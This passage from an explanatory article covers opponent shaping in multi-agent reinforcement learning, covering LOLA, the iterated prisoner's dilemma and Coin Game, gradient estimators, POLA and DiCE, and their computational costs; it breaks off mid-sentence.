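# Opponent shaping in general-sum reinforcement learning: methods for influencing how other players learn, and what they cost

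## Why do independent learners end up defecting on each other?

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A player using one of these methods changes its own behaviour partly to influence how the other players learn. "Opponent" means any other player, friendly or not. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the earliest of these methods, LOLA, to address a specific problem. When each of several learners tries only to improve its own score, all of them often end up with less than they could have had.

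The problem arises in general-sum games, where players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide, so one outcome can be better than another for everybody. In a two-player zero-sum game, the payoffs always add up to zero, so the players have nothing to gain from cooperating. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) defines a social dilemma as a general-sum game in which each player has a short-term reason to act selfishly, although everyone loses if all of them do. Its examples include drivers who weigh speed against safety and countries that weigh industrial output against global emissions.

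### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and receive these payoffs, player 1's first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each player's payoff in the table starts at −2. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. In a single round, defecting therefore earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Both players defect and get −2, although each would get −1 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

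In the iterated version, the same two players play repeatedly and can respond to earlier rounds. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Most of the work on this game uses memory-one policies, which depend only on what both players did in the previous round. Such a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: p(start) for the opening round, then p(CC), p(CD), p(DC) and p(DD), where the first letter is the player's own last move. Foerster and colleagues justify this restriction with a proof by William Press and Freeman Dyson that a player with a good memory-one policy can in effect force the whole game to be played with memory-one policies.

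Players try to maximise their expected discounted return. For player 1 this is

$$V^1 = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r^1_t\right],$$

where r¹ is the reward in round t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. One can read γ as the chance that the game goes on for another round. Multiplying V¹ by (1 − γ) turns it into an average per round, which is easier to compare with the table.

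Suppose player 2 plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. If player 1 always cooperates, it earns −1 per round. If it always defects, it earns 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, a discounted average of −2γ per round. Cooperation is at least as good once γ reaches 1/2. The threshold is the same for defecting only once, which gains player 1 1 point now and loses it 2 in the next round. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96, where permanent defection earns −1.92 per round against −1 for cooperation, so the incentive to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player is large.

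Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium at this discount factor, but so are two players who always defect. By the folk theorem of game theory, the infinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, name this as one of two basic difficulties for independent learners, who can reach an equilibrium and still do badly. The other is that each player's environment contains the other player, who is also changing.

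### What a naive learner's gradient contains

A naive learner ignores that second difficulty. It treats the other player's policy as fixed and takes a small step in the direction that most increases its own return. With θ¹ and θ² for the parameters of the two policies and δ for the step size, the update is

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2).$$

Methods that climb the gradient of the return in this way go by the name of policy gradient methods. For two memory-one policies in the prisoner's dilemma, a formula gives V¹ exactly, and so its gradient too. In larger games the learner has to estimate the gradient from play, usually with the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE:

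$$\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(R^1_t - b(s_t)\right)\nabla_{\theta^1}\log \pi^1(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here π¹(a|s) is the probability that player 1's policy takes action a in state s, R¹ is the discounted return from round t onward, and b is a baseline, usually the return the player expects in that state. After playing many games, the learner makes actions in each state more likely if they led to returns above the baseline and less likely if they led to returns below it. The learner doesn't need to know the rules, but its estimate of the gradient is noisy, so Foerster and colleagues averaged over batches of 4,000 games.

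Untrained players act more or less at random, so consider an opponent that plays 50/50 in every state. Cooperating against it earns −1 or −3 with equal chance, an average of −2. Defecting earns 0 or −2, an average of −1. Defecting therefore gains 1 per round, and it doesn't reduce later rewards because the opponent keeps playing 50/50 whatever the learner does. If the learner also starts at 50/50, the derivative of its per-round return is −(1 − γ) for p(start) and −γ/4 for each of the other four cooperation probabilities. At γ = 0.96, these are −0.04 and −0.24. All five derivatives favour defection, and no change in the learner's own policy can make any of them positive while the opponent plays at random.

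Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give the general condition for opponents that react only to the learner's last move. Let r be how much more likely such an opponent is to cooperate after the learner cooperated than after it defected. In an undiscounted game, the learner gains by cooperating more only if r exceeds the ratio of the cost of cooperating to its benefit, which is 1/2 with the payoffs above. Discounting raises this threshold to 1/(2γ), or about 0.52 at γ = 0.96. Tit-for-tat has r = 1, well above the threshold, and a random player has r = 0. Two new learners both start with r near zero, so each lowers all its probabilities of cooperating. As these probabilities fall, the differences between them also shrink, so neither learner comes to give the other a reason to cooperate.

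Suppose player 1 becomes slightly more reciprocal, cooperating a little more after player 2 cooperates and a little less after player 2 defects. Against a random opponent, these changes cancel and player 1 gains nothing immediately. The benefit would come later, through player 2's learning. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024) describes the same two random players and explains that defection would start to bring player 2 less reward and cooperation more, so player 2 would learn to cooperate. The naive gradient omits this effect, the only one that would make reciprocity worthwhile, because it holds player 2's parameters θ² fixed. Opponent shaping tries to account for it.

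### How general is the failure?

In the experiments of Foerster and colleagues, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round at the end of training across 50 runs, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection. The average was the same with exact and sampled gradients, so sampling noise does not explain the defection. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the result and varied the reward for cooperating, but naive learners did not learn tit-for-tat at any setting.

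Large language models can also learn to defect, even though they begin with human-like habits of cooperation. Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves relabelled A and B to keep the models from recognising the game. All of them initially earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, but drifted down to it during ordinary reinforcement learning. The same happened in two bargaining games. In one, Trust-and-Split, the players can exchange messages before dividing coins worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. The trained models told each other the truth about who valued the coins more, but then both proposed to take all of them.

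Independent learners can sometimes learn to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves this for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state instead of following a policy gradient. The learner plays against a copy of itself that shares the same table of values. If the table initially overestimates the value of cooperating, mutual defection lowers the estimated value of defecting until both copies try cooperating at the same moment. They then settle on win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and otherwise defects. The proof's conditions are narrow. With the payoffs used here, it requires a discount factor of γ > 1, which is impossible. And if the initial values come from uniformly random play, the learner starts from always defecting, the only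 stable policy under such play.

Wolfe and Plotkin found an exception with learners closer to the naive learner. They simulated 2,500 gradient learners, each improving its average payoff against the whole population. When all learned at the same rate, all ended up defecting. When the rates varied widely, the population reached generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. The slow learners kept reciprocating while the fast ones stopped, and enough reciprocity survived for cooperation to raise a learner's average payoff. Two learners have no wider population to preserve reciprocity, and a pair still ended in mutual defection even when Wolfe and Plotkin added noise to the updates.

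### Why not simply train players to cooperate?

A player that cooperates unconditionally earns −3 per round against a defector. It also teaches other learners to defect. Because its behaviour does not depend on theirs, r = 0, and a naive learner gains 1 per round by defecting against it, exactly as it would against a random player.

Another idea is to change the rewards so that each player maximises the sum V¹ + V². Cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the sum rises by 1, and the gradient against a random opponent now points to cooperation in every state. This works as long as every player is trained this way. Piche and colleagues tried it in Trust-and-Split, where agents trained on summed rewards earned 49.9 per round with each other, close to the maximum. When paired with selfish agents, trained on their own rewards, they earned 17.5 and the selfish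 agents earned 50.6. Two selfish agents earn 27.5 each, so the cooperators would have done better by being selfish too.

Shared rewards also require someone with authority over all the players. Meulemans and colleagues point out that joint training usually takes too many resources, and is impossible when different parties must develop their agents separately. A self-interested party has no reason to maximize the sum of everyone's rewards, though it would benefit if the others did.

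Researchers instead look for reciprocity-based cooperation, which Zhao and colleagues define as cooperating if and only if the others cooperate. Tit-for-tat, the simplest example, protects a player against defectors and makes cooperation the most rewarding behavior for a self-interested learner to discover. Zhao and colleagues' comparisons leave out methods that alter the players' objectives, because such methods can lead to unconditional cooperation.

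### The Coin Game

The prisoner's dilemma is small enough to solve with a formula, and a method may succeed there for that reason. Many papers add iterated matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Its only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. The usual harder test is the Coin Game, from *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017). A red player and a blue player move around a small grid, often three squares by three, that holds one red or blue coin at a time. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. A player who leaves such a coin alone gives up 1 point and saves the other player 2, the same trade as in the prisoner's dilemma.

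If both players take coins of either colour, each collects half of the coins and gains an average of half a point per coin. Each also loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of its colour. This happens with a quarter of the coins, so the average loss is also half a point per coin and the net score is zero. If both take only their own colour, they can earn up to 1/3 of a point per time step on the three-by-three grid, according to Zhao and colleagues.

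This game has no single action that means "cooperate". A step to the left may be the start of a theft or a way of keeping clear, and a player has to learn how to reach coins before it can learn whose coins to take. To punish a theft, a player must remember it, wait for a coin of the thief's colour and get there first, so the consequences of defecting arrive many moves later. Five probabilities are no longer enough to describe a policy. Foerster and colleagues used recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from step to step. No formula gives V¹ for such policies, leaving only noisy estimates from sampled play.

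Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the rules vary. For example, the colour of each new coin is random in Foerster and colleagues' version but alternates in Zhao and colleagues'. Naive learners fail in this game much as they do in the matrix game. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, they learned to move and collect coins well enough, but picked them up regardless of colour.

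## How does LOLA influence the way another player learns?

A LOLA player tries to maximise the return it would get after the other player's next learning step, whereas a naive learner tries to maximise its return against the other player's current policy. The other player learns from the rewards it earns against the LOLA player, so the LOLA player can influence that step by changing its own policy. Researchers at OpenAI and the University of Oxford developed the method, which OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017) presented as a way for a learner to account for other players' learning.

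### The update rule

Let player 1 use LOLA. It assumes that player 2 is a naive learner with step size η, whose next step will be

$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2).$$

Player 1 then tries to maximise V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its return after this imagined update. If the update is small, a first-order Taylor expansion puts this return at about

$$V^1 + \left(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\right)^\top \Delta\theta^2,$$

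where V¹ and its gradient are those at the players' current parameters.

The added term compares the direction player 2 is about to move with the direction player 1 would like it to move. It is positive if the two broadly agree and negative if they conflict.

To find its own update, player 1 differentiates this expression with respect to θ¹. Both factors of the added term depend on θ¹, so the full derivative is

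$$\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1)^\top \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2 + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2)^\top \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1.$$

Here ∇₁∇₂V² (short for the version with θ¹ and θ²) is a matrix of second derivatives, with a row for each of player 2's parameters and a column for each of player 1's. It measures how player 2's gradient changes when player 1 changes its policy. Multiplying it by ∇₂V¹ weights each of those changes by its value to player 1. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, calls this product "shape" and the product containing ∇₁∇₂V¹ "anticipate". The "anticipate" product accounts for how player 1's own best direction may change once player 2 has moved.

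Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipation term. They treated ∇₂V¹ as a constant during differentiation, because their interest was in changing the direction of the other player's learning, and left the effect of the missing term to future work. Their rule is therefore

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1)^\top \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2.$$

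Many later papers use the name LOLA for a slightly different rule. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) keep the anticipation term in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, and point out that LOLA-DiCE, a later version for sampled play, does too. Zhao and colleagues skip the Taylor expansion and differentiate V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) directly, which they found easier to implement and generally more consistent. *COLA* (2022) calls the version with the expansion "Taylor" LOLA and the version without it "exact" LOLA. In the 2017 paper, however, "exact" means that the players compute their gradients from a formula instead of estimating them from play.

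Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) prove in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* that the split into a direct effect and a shaping effect holds for any internal state of the other player that changes by a differentiable rule. In LOLA, this state is the other player's policy parameters, θ². In the paper's own method, it is the other player's beliefs about the shaper's hidden role in the game.

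### An example with two numbers

Suppose player 1 chooses a number x and player 2 chooses a number y, with returns

$$V^1 = 2y - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2, \qquad V^2 = xy - \tfrac{1}{2}y^2.$$

Player 1's payoff rises with y and falls as x moves away from zero. Player 2's gradient is x − y, so Player 2 keeps moving y towards x.

A naive player 1 treats y as fixed, so its gradient is −x. It settles at x = 0, player 2 follows to y = 0, and both receive a payoff of zero. For a LOLA player, ∇₂V¹ is 2 and ∇₁∇₂V² is 1, so the shaping term adds 2η to the gradient. The update becomes x ← x + δ(2η − x), which settles at x = 2η, and player 2 follows to y = 2η. The anticipation term is zero in this game, so dropping it makes no difference.

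| Assumed step size η | Final x and y | Player 1's return | Player 2's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Both players gain at η = 0.5, but player 1 stops raising x too early. Player 2 always ends up at y = x, so player 1's final return is 2x − x²/2, which is highest at x = 2. Player 1 stops at x = 1 because LOLA accounts for only one of player 2's updates. Raising x by 1 raises the predicted y by only 0.5, although the actual y eventually rises by 1. With η = 1, a single predicted update takes player 2 all the way to y = x, and player 1 reaches its optimum. With larger values of η, player 1 overestimates its influence and raises x too far. Above η = 2, it would have done better as a naive learner.

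The table doesn't include player 2's real step size, which determines how quickly y reaches x but not where either player ends up. Hutter also treats η as a choice separate from the other player's real learning rate. A value near zero gives a naive learner, and a value far above the real rate amounts to looking several steps ahead. Choosing η well therefore requires some knowledge of how far the other player will eventually respond.

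The only Nash equilibrium of this game is x = y = 0, and LOLA moves away from it because the shaping term is nonzero there. Moving away benefits both players in this game, but Letcher and colleagues constructed another game in which the same property leaves both worse off.

### Why prediction alone is not enough

Learners that predicted the other player's next step existed before LOLA. In *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, Zhang and Lesser (2010) had each player compute its gradient against its prediction of the other's next strategy instead of the other's current one. They proved that, if the prediction does not reach too far ahead, the players' strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player, two-action game played repeatedly. This also holds if only one player uses the method and the other follows its ordinary gradient. The proof covers strategies that consist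 of a single probability and do not respond to earlier rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, such strategies converge to mutual defection.

Letcher and colleagues call this approach LookAhead. A LookAhead player also evaluates V¹ at θ² + Δθ², but holds Δθ² constant when it differentiates. This keeps the anticipation term and removes the shaping term, whereas Foerster and colleagues did the reverse. In the example above, a LookAhead player correctly predicts that y will move towards x, but because it doesn't try to alter that step, its gradient is still −x and it still settles at zero. In Letcher and colleagues' experiments with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, LookAhead players mostly defected.

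*Learning from induced changes in opponent (re)actions in multi-agent games* ('t Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré, 2005) described a method with a similar aim to LOLA's, although Foerster and colleagues believed that LOLA was the first method in multi-agent reinforcement learning to aim at shaping how others learn. The 2005 learner estimated from play how its own actions changed the opponent's later policy, and corrected its gradient accordingly. Two copies of it learned a form of tit-for-tat. A LOLA player instead calculates its influence by differentiating the learning rule it assumes the other player follows, so it does not have to observe that influence first.

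### From random play towards tit-for-tat

The shaping term can be worked out for the iterated prisoner's dilemma too. Consider again two players who cooperate half of the time in every state, where the naive gradient favours defection throughout. Let the parameters be the five cooperation probabilities and measure returns per round, with γ = 0.96. Player 1's derivatives are then:

| Player 1's probability of cooperating | Naive gradient | Shaping term |
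|---|---|---|
| p(start) | −0.04 | 0 |
| p(CC) | −0.24 | +0.445η |
| p(CD) | −0.24 | −0.445η |
| p(DC) | −0.24 | +0.445η |
| p(DD) | −0.24 | −0.445η |

Player 1 would gain if player 2 cooperated more in any state, so every entry of ∇₂V¹ is positive. Player 2's gradient shifts towards cooperation when player 1 becomes more likely to cooperate after player 2 cooperates, or less likely to cooperate after player 2 defects. The shaping term therefore raises p(CC) and p(DC) and lowers p(CD) and p(DD), moving player 1 towards tit-for-tat.

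If η is above about 0.54, the shaping term outweighs the immediate loss from cooperating, and p(CC) and p(DC) rise from the first update. With a smaller η, all four probabilities fall at first, but p(CC) and p(DC) fall more slowly than the other two, so player 1 still becomes more reciprocal. When both players use LOLA, each soon faces an opponent that reciprocates to some degree. Once that reciprocity exceeds the threshold of about 0.52, the naive gradient also points towards cooperation.

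A LookAhead player, by contrast, predicts from the same starting point that player 2 will lower its four later probabilities of cooperating by equal amounts. The predicted player 2 still ignores what player 1 does, so player 1 still does better by defecting.

A LOLA player can also shape another player's learning by refusing money, as in Hutter's version of the ultimatum game. A proposer divides $10 either equally or 8 to 2 in its own favour, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The responder always accepts equal splits and learns how often to accept unequal ones. Since $2 is better than nothing, a naive responder accepts unequal splits increasingly often. But the proposer's gradient favours equal splits only while the responder accepts fewer than 5/8 of the unequal ones. With η = 1, a LOLA responder lowers its acceptance rate over part of the range of policies, giving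 up the $2 to push the proposer's learning towards equal splits.

### Estimating the update from play

In larger games, players have no formula for V¹ or V² and must estimate the derivatives from sampled games. The score-function estimator supplies ∇₁V¹, and it supplies ∇₂V¹ in the same way by combining player 1's rewards with the log-probabilities of player 2's actions. For the matrix of second derivatives, Foerster and colleagues extended the estimator:

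$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r^2_t \left(\sum_{l \le t} \nabla_{\theta^2}\log \pi^2(a^2_l \mid s_l)\right)\left(\sum_{l \le t} \nabla_{\theta^1}\log \pi^1(a^1_l \mid s_l)\right)^\top\right].$$

Because the two players choose their actions independently in each state, the probability of a whole game is a product of factors that each depend on only θ¹, only θ², or neither. Differentiating once with respect to each player's parameters produces the two sums. The estimator multiplies each of player 2's rewards by the product of these sums, which depend on both players' actions up to that point. If player 2 tends to earn more after a certain combination of moves, the corresponding entry of the matrix is positive.

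The estimate is correct on average, but it is noisier in longer games because both sums have more terms. The players in these experiments updated their policies only between large batches of parallel games. Foerster and colleagues compare this to a fleet of self-driving cars whose manufacturer collects driving data, retrains the policy and sends it out again.

For this calculation, player 1 has to know player 2's rewards, and it needs θ² to compute how the log-probabilities of player 2's actions change. A competitor would normally keep both to itself.

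Opponent modelling removes the need to see θ². Player 1 watches player 2's actions and fits a policy that makes them as likely as possible:

$$\hat\theta^2 = \arg\max_{\theta^2} \sum_t \log \pi^2(a^2_t \mid s_t).$$

Player 1 fits a model of player 2's policy to the games they have played, then uses the fitted parameters in place of the real ones. Because player 2 keeps learning, player 1 keeps refitting the model to the most recent games. Player 1 still has to know player 2's rewards and assumes that player 2 takes naive steps of size η.

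### Results in the matrix games

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA players and pairs of naive learners 50 times each, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma and on iterated matching pennies. They did so once with gradients from the formula and once with sampled estimates. Standard deviations are in brackets:

| Pair of players | Prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat | Prisoner's dilemma: return per round | Matching pennies: equilibrium play | Matching pennies: return per round |
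|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, formula | 20.8% | −1.98 (0.14) | 0.0% | 0 (0.37) |
| LOLA, formula | 81.0% | −1.06 (0.19) | 98.8% | 0 (0.02) |
| Naive, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 (0.00) | 13.2% | 0 (0.19) |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 (0.34) | 93.2% | 0 (0.06) |

With gradients from the formula, LOLA players earned close to −1, the payoff for steady mutual cooperation, and most of them played tit-for-tat. Sampling noise made this outcome less reliable but did not remove the effect. The returns are better evidence of cooperation than the tit-for-tat percentages, because a tit-for-tat player who meets a defector still ends up near −2. For example, the 20.8% for naive learners does not mean that a fifth of those pairs cooperated, since their average return would then have been about −1.8.

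In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) replicated the main result with their own implementation, obtaining −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learners.

In these pairings, each LOLA player modelled its opponent as a naive learner but faced another LOLA player. *COLA* calls the method inconsistent for this reason. The false assumption did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players' shaping terms push towards reciprocity.

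Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so the average return is always zero and the spread matters more. Naive learners drifted to nearly deterministic policies, which the other player could exploit, and their returns swung widely. LOLA players settled close to the 50/50 equilibrium. A simpler zero-sum game used by Letcher and colleagues, with returns V¹ = xy and V² = −xy up to a choice of sign, shows why. Naive gradients make the pair (x, y) circle around the equilibrium at (0, 0), and each step takes it slightly further out. LOLA adds −ηx to player 1's gradient and −ηy to player 2's. Both terms pull towards zero, so the pair spirals inwards if the steps are small enough. Foerster and colleagues similarly suggest that in matching pennies, exploiting the other player's deviation from 50/50 raises the immediate return but exposes the exploiter to the other player's next learning step.

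### The round-robin tournament

Foerster and colleagues also entered LOLA in a tournament against four established learning algorithms. Two were Q-learners, one estimating the value of its own actions and the other the value of joint actions. The third, policy hill-climbing, shifts probability towards the action with the highest estimated value. The fourth, WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), adjusts its learning rate according to whether it is winning or losing. Every pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. Using gradients from the formula, LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies it finished near the middle, within the margin of error of the others.

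None of the four opponents learns exactly as LOLA assumes, so the prisoner's dilemma result suggests that LOLA's model of its opponent can be somewhat wrong and still be useful. Foerster and colleagues conclude that LOLA successfully shaped the other algorithms. A high average return is only indirect evidence of this, because a player could also get one by resisting exploitation. The average also depends on which algorithms LOLA played against, and none of those tried to shape its opponents.

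A more recent tournament by Lee and colleagues gave a similar ranking against stronger opponents. They entered LOLA with opponent modelling against several newer shaping methods, with 50 updates per pairing. LOLA came second of nine in the prisoner's dilemma and sixth of seven in matching pennies, where it ranked ahead of only the naive learner. This fits how the shaping term works, because a player can offer the other something in return for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but not in a zero-sum game like matching pennies.

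### The Coin Game

Foerster and colleagues used the Coin Game to test whether the sampled version of LOLA would work with neural networks. Each player's policy was a recurrent network with 32 hidden units, which received the grid through two convolutional layers. They trained each kind of pair ten times. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while LOLA players picked up their own colour about 80% of the time. That share was about 60% when LOLA players used opponent modelling.

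If a share f of the coins goes to the player of the matching colour, the two players together score 2f − 1 per coin, which is 0 for indiscriminate play and 1 for full cooperation. LOLA with access to the real parameters scored 0.6 per coin (at 80%), while LOLA with opponent modelling scored 0.2 (at 60%), so opponent modelling lost about two thirds of the gain over indiscriminate play. The players with opponent modelling were also less stable during training.

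Another player's parameters are hard to infer partly because many different parameter settings describe the same neural-network policy. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes θ² but not the player's actions, so observing those actions cannot reveal the true parameters. A LOLA player uses the gradient with respect to those parameters, and two networks that act identically now can change differently after the same kind of gradient step. Errors in the fitted model therefore add noise and bias to the shaping term. Zhao and colleagues later modified LOLA to reduce its dependence on how a policy is parameterised.

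The share of own-colour coins also does not show what kind of cooperation the networks had learned. A player that never takes the other's coins gets the same score whether or not it would retaliate if the other player took its coins. In the prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues could read reciprocity directly from the five probabilities. For the Coin Game, they reported only the colours of the collected coins and the points, which cannot distinguish reciprocity from unconditional cooperation.

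## Why is it expensive to imagine another player's parameter updates?

LOLA takes little compute in the memory-one prisoner's dilemma, where each policy has only five parameters and a formula gives both players' returns. Most of Zhao and colleagues' experiments in this setting took minutes on CPUs. When they gave the players recurrent networks that remember the whole game, and had to estimate returns from play, one training run took 8 to 10 hours on a GPU. A run in the Coin Game took about 24 hours.

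Naive learners also slow down when they move to networks and sampled play, but imagining another player's updates adds extra work. Computing the matrix of second derivatives is one of the easiest parts of this work to avoid, although it looks like the largest.

### The matrix of second derivatives

If both policies are networks with 100,000 parameters, the matrix ∇₁∇₂V² in LOLA's shaping term has 10¹⁰ entries and takes up 40 gigabytes at 4 bytes per entry. With a million parameters each, it would take up 4 terabytes.

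Player 1 never needs the matrix itself, only its product with the vector ∇₂V¹, and this product has just 100,000 entries. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, describe how to compute such a product directly. Applied to LOLA, player 1 first computes v = ∇₂V¹ and holds it fixed. It then multiplies v by player 2's gradient, which gives a single number, and differentiates that number with respect to θ¹:

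$$v^\top \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2 = \nabla_{\theta^1}\left(v^\top \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2\right).$$

In the earlier example with two numbers, v is 2 and player 2's gradient is x − y. Their product is 2(x − y), and its derivative with respect to x is 2. Multiplying by η gives the shaping term 2η, as before.

Automatic differentiation can compute the gradient of a single number in a small multiple of the time it takes to compute the number, regardless of the number of parameters. The shaping term therefore takes only a few times as long to compute as an ordinary gradient.

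### Unrolling several steps

One imagined step is often too few. In the same example with η = 0.5, it took player 1 only to x = 1, short of its optimum at x = 2. Suppose player 1 imagines K updates in a row instead. Each update closes a share η of the gap between y and x, so raising x by 1 raises the predicted y by 1 − (1 − η)ᴷ, and player 1 settles at

$$x = 2\left(1 - (1-\eta)^K\right).$$

For K = 1, 2 and 3, this gives x = 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Player 1's final return rises from 1.5 to 1.88 and then 1.97, close to the maximum of 2. If player 1 assumes smaller steps, it has to imagine more of them. With η = 0.1, it needs 29 steps to bring x within 5% of the best value.

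For policies with many parameters, let Jₖ be the matrix that describes how player 2's parameters after k imagined steps depend on θ¹. It starts at zero and changes with each step:

$$J_{k+1} = \left(I + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2\right) J_k + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2.$$

The last term is the direct influence of θ¹ on the new step. The first term carries forward the influence of θ¹ on earlier steps, which changes because player 2's gradient also depends on player 2's current parameters. In the example, ∇₂∇₂V² is −1, which gives the factor 1 − η.

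Player 1 can again avoid building these matrices by working backwards through the steps from the final return, but it then has to keep the full computation of every step in memory until it gets back to the first. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to K. So does running time, even on parallel hardware, because each step starts from the result of the one before. Aghajohari and colleagues name the large stored computation and the need to run the steps in sequence as the main drawback of differentiating through another player's learning.

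Most of this memory holds records of play. Zhao and colleagues used batches of 2,000 games with 50 time steps each, and networks that carry 64 numbers from one time step to the next. Storing just those numbers at every time step takes 6.4 million entries per network and batch, while the recurrent part of the network has about 25,000 parameters. If memory is fixed, imagining more updates leaves room for fewer games per update, which makes each update noisier.

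### New games for every imagined step

After an imagined update, player 2 would play differently, so the games that player 1 has already collected no longer show what would happen next. LOLA-DiCE, the version of LOLA in the *DiCE* paper, handles this by simulating new games:

1. Player 1 simulates a batch of games between its own policy and the imagined player 2.
2. It uses them to compute player 2's next update, and repeats both steps until it has imagined K updates.
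3. It simulates one more batch against the final imagined player 2, and uses that batch to update θ¹.

One update thus takes K + 1 batches, while a naive learner needs one. POLA, the variant of LOLA by Zhao and colleagues, repeats the whole procedure M times before player 2 makes a real update, always restarting the imagined player 2 from its real parameters. That takes M(K + 1) batches. With the settings that Zhao and colleagues report, the totals are:

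| Method | M | K | Batches before player 2 really updates | Simulated games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner (REINFORCE) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2,000 |
| LOLA-DiCE | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4,000 |
| POLA | 200 | 2 | 600 | 1,200,000 |
| POLA with opponent modelling, Coin Game | 200 | 4 | 1,000 | 2,000,000 |

With opponent modelling, player 1 also watches 200 batches of real games between updates, another 400,000 games, to fit its model of player 2.

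These totals overstate POLA's disadvantage, because its 200 steps move the policy much further than one step does. Per step, POLA uses three batches and LOLA-DiCE uses two. Zhao and colleagues compare the methods by number of steps, and say that counting batches instead would not change their conclusions. In the prisoner's dilemma, they did little tuning and expect that fewer than 200 steps would have been enough.

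Player 1 could save simulation time by reusing the same games for several steps, giving more weight to actions that the new policy takes more often than the old one. When Zhao and colleagues did this for player 1's own M steps, the players learned reciprocity much less consistently.

### Why the estimates are so noisy

LOLA's sampled estimator multiplies two sums, one for each player. Each sum adds up that player's scores, which are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions the player has taken so far. A score is zero on average, but the sum can be far from zero in any particular game, and multiplying two such sums magnifies the noise.

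Suppose each player's policy has a single parameter, its probability of cooperating, which is currently 1/2. A player's score is +2 when it cooperates and −2 when it defects, which gives a variance of 4, so the sum of its scores over 50 rounds has a variance of 200. Suppose also that the reward in round 50 is always −1, whatever the players do. This reward adds a variance of 200 to an estimate of the ordinary gradient and 200 × 200 = 40,000 to an estimate of the mixed second derivative. To reduce the standard error from this source to 1, player 1 would have to average over 200 games for the gradient and 40,000 for the second derivative. For a reward in round 100, the numbers are 400 and 160,000. Discounting reduces the weight of late rewards equally in both estimates.

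All of this is noise, because a constant reward gives player 1 no information about the effect of anyone's actions. Subtracting a baseline of −1 would remove it completely. Baselines are standard for ordinary gradients, but extending them to second derivatives took further work.

### DiCE and Loaded DiCE

Researchers first needed a way to get correct second derivatives from standard software. To estimate player 2's gradient, a programmer normally writes down the sum over rounds of log π²(aₜ|sₜ) times the return from round t onward, and the software differentiates it with respect to θ². This gives a correct first derivative. But the software treats the sampled returns as constants that don't depend on θ¹, so differentiating again with respect to θ¹ gives zero and the shaping term disappears. Foerster and colleagues therefore had to derive the second-order estimator for the original LOLA by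 hand.

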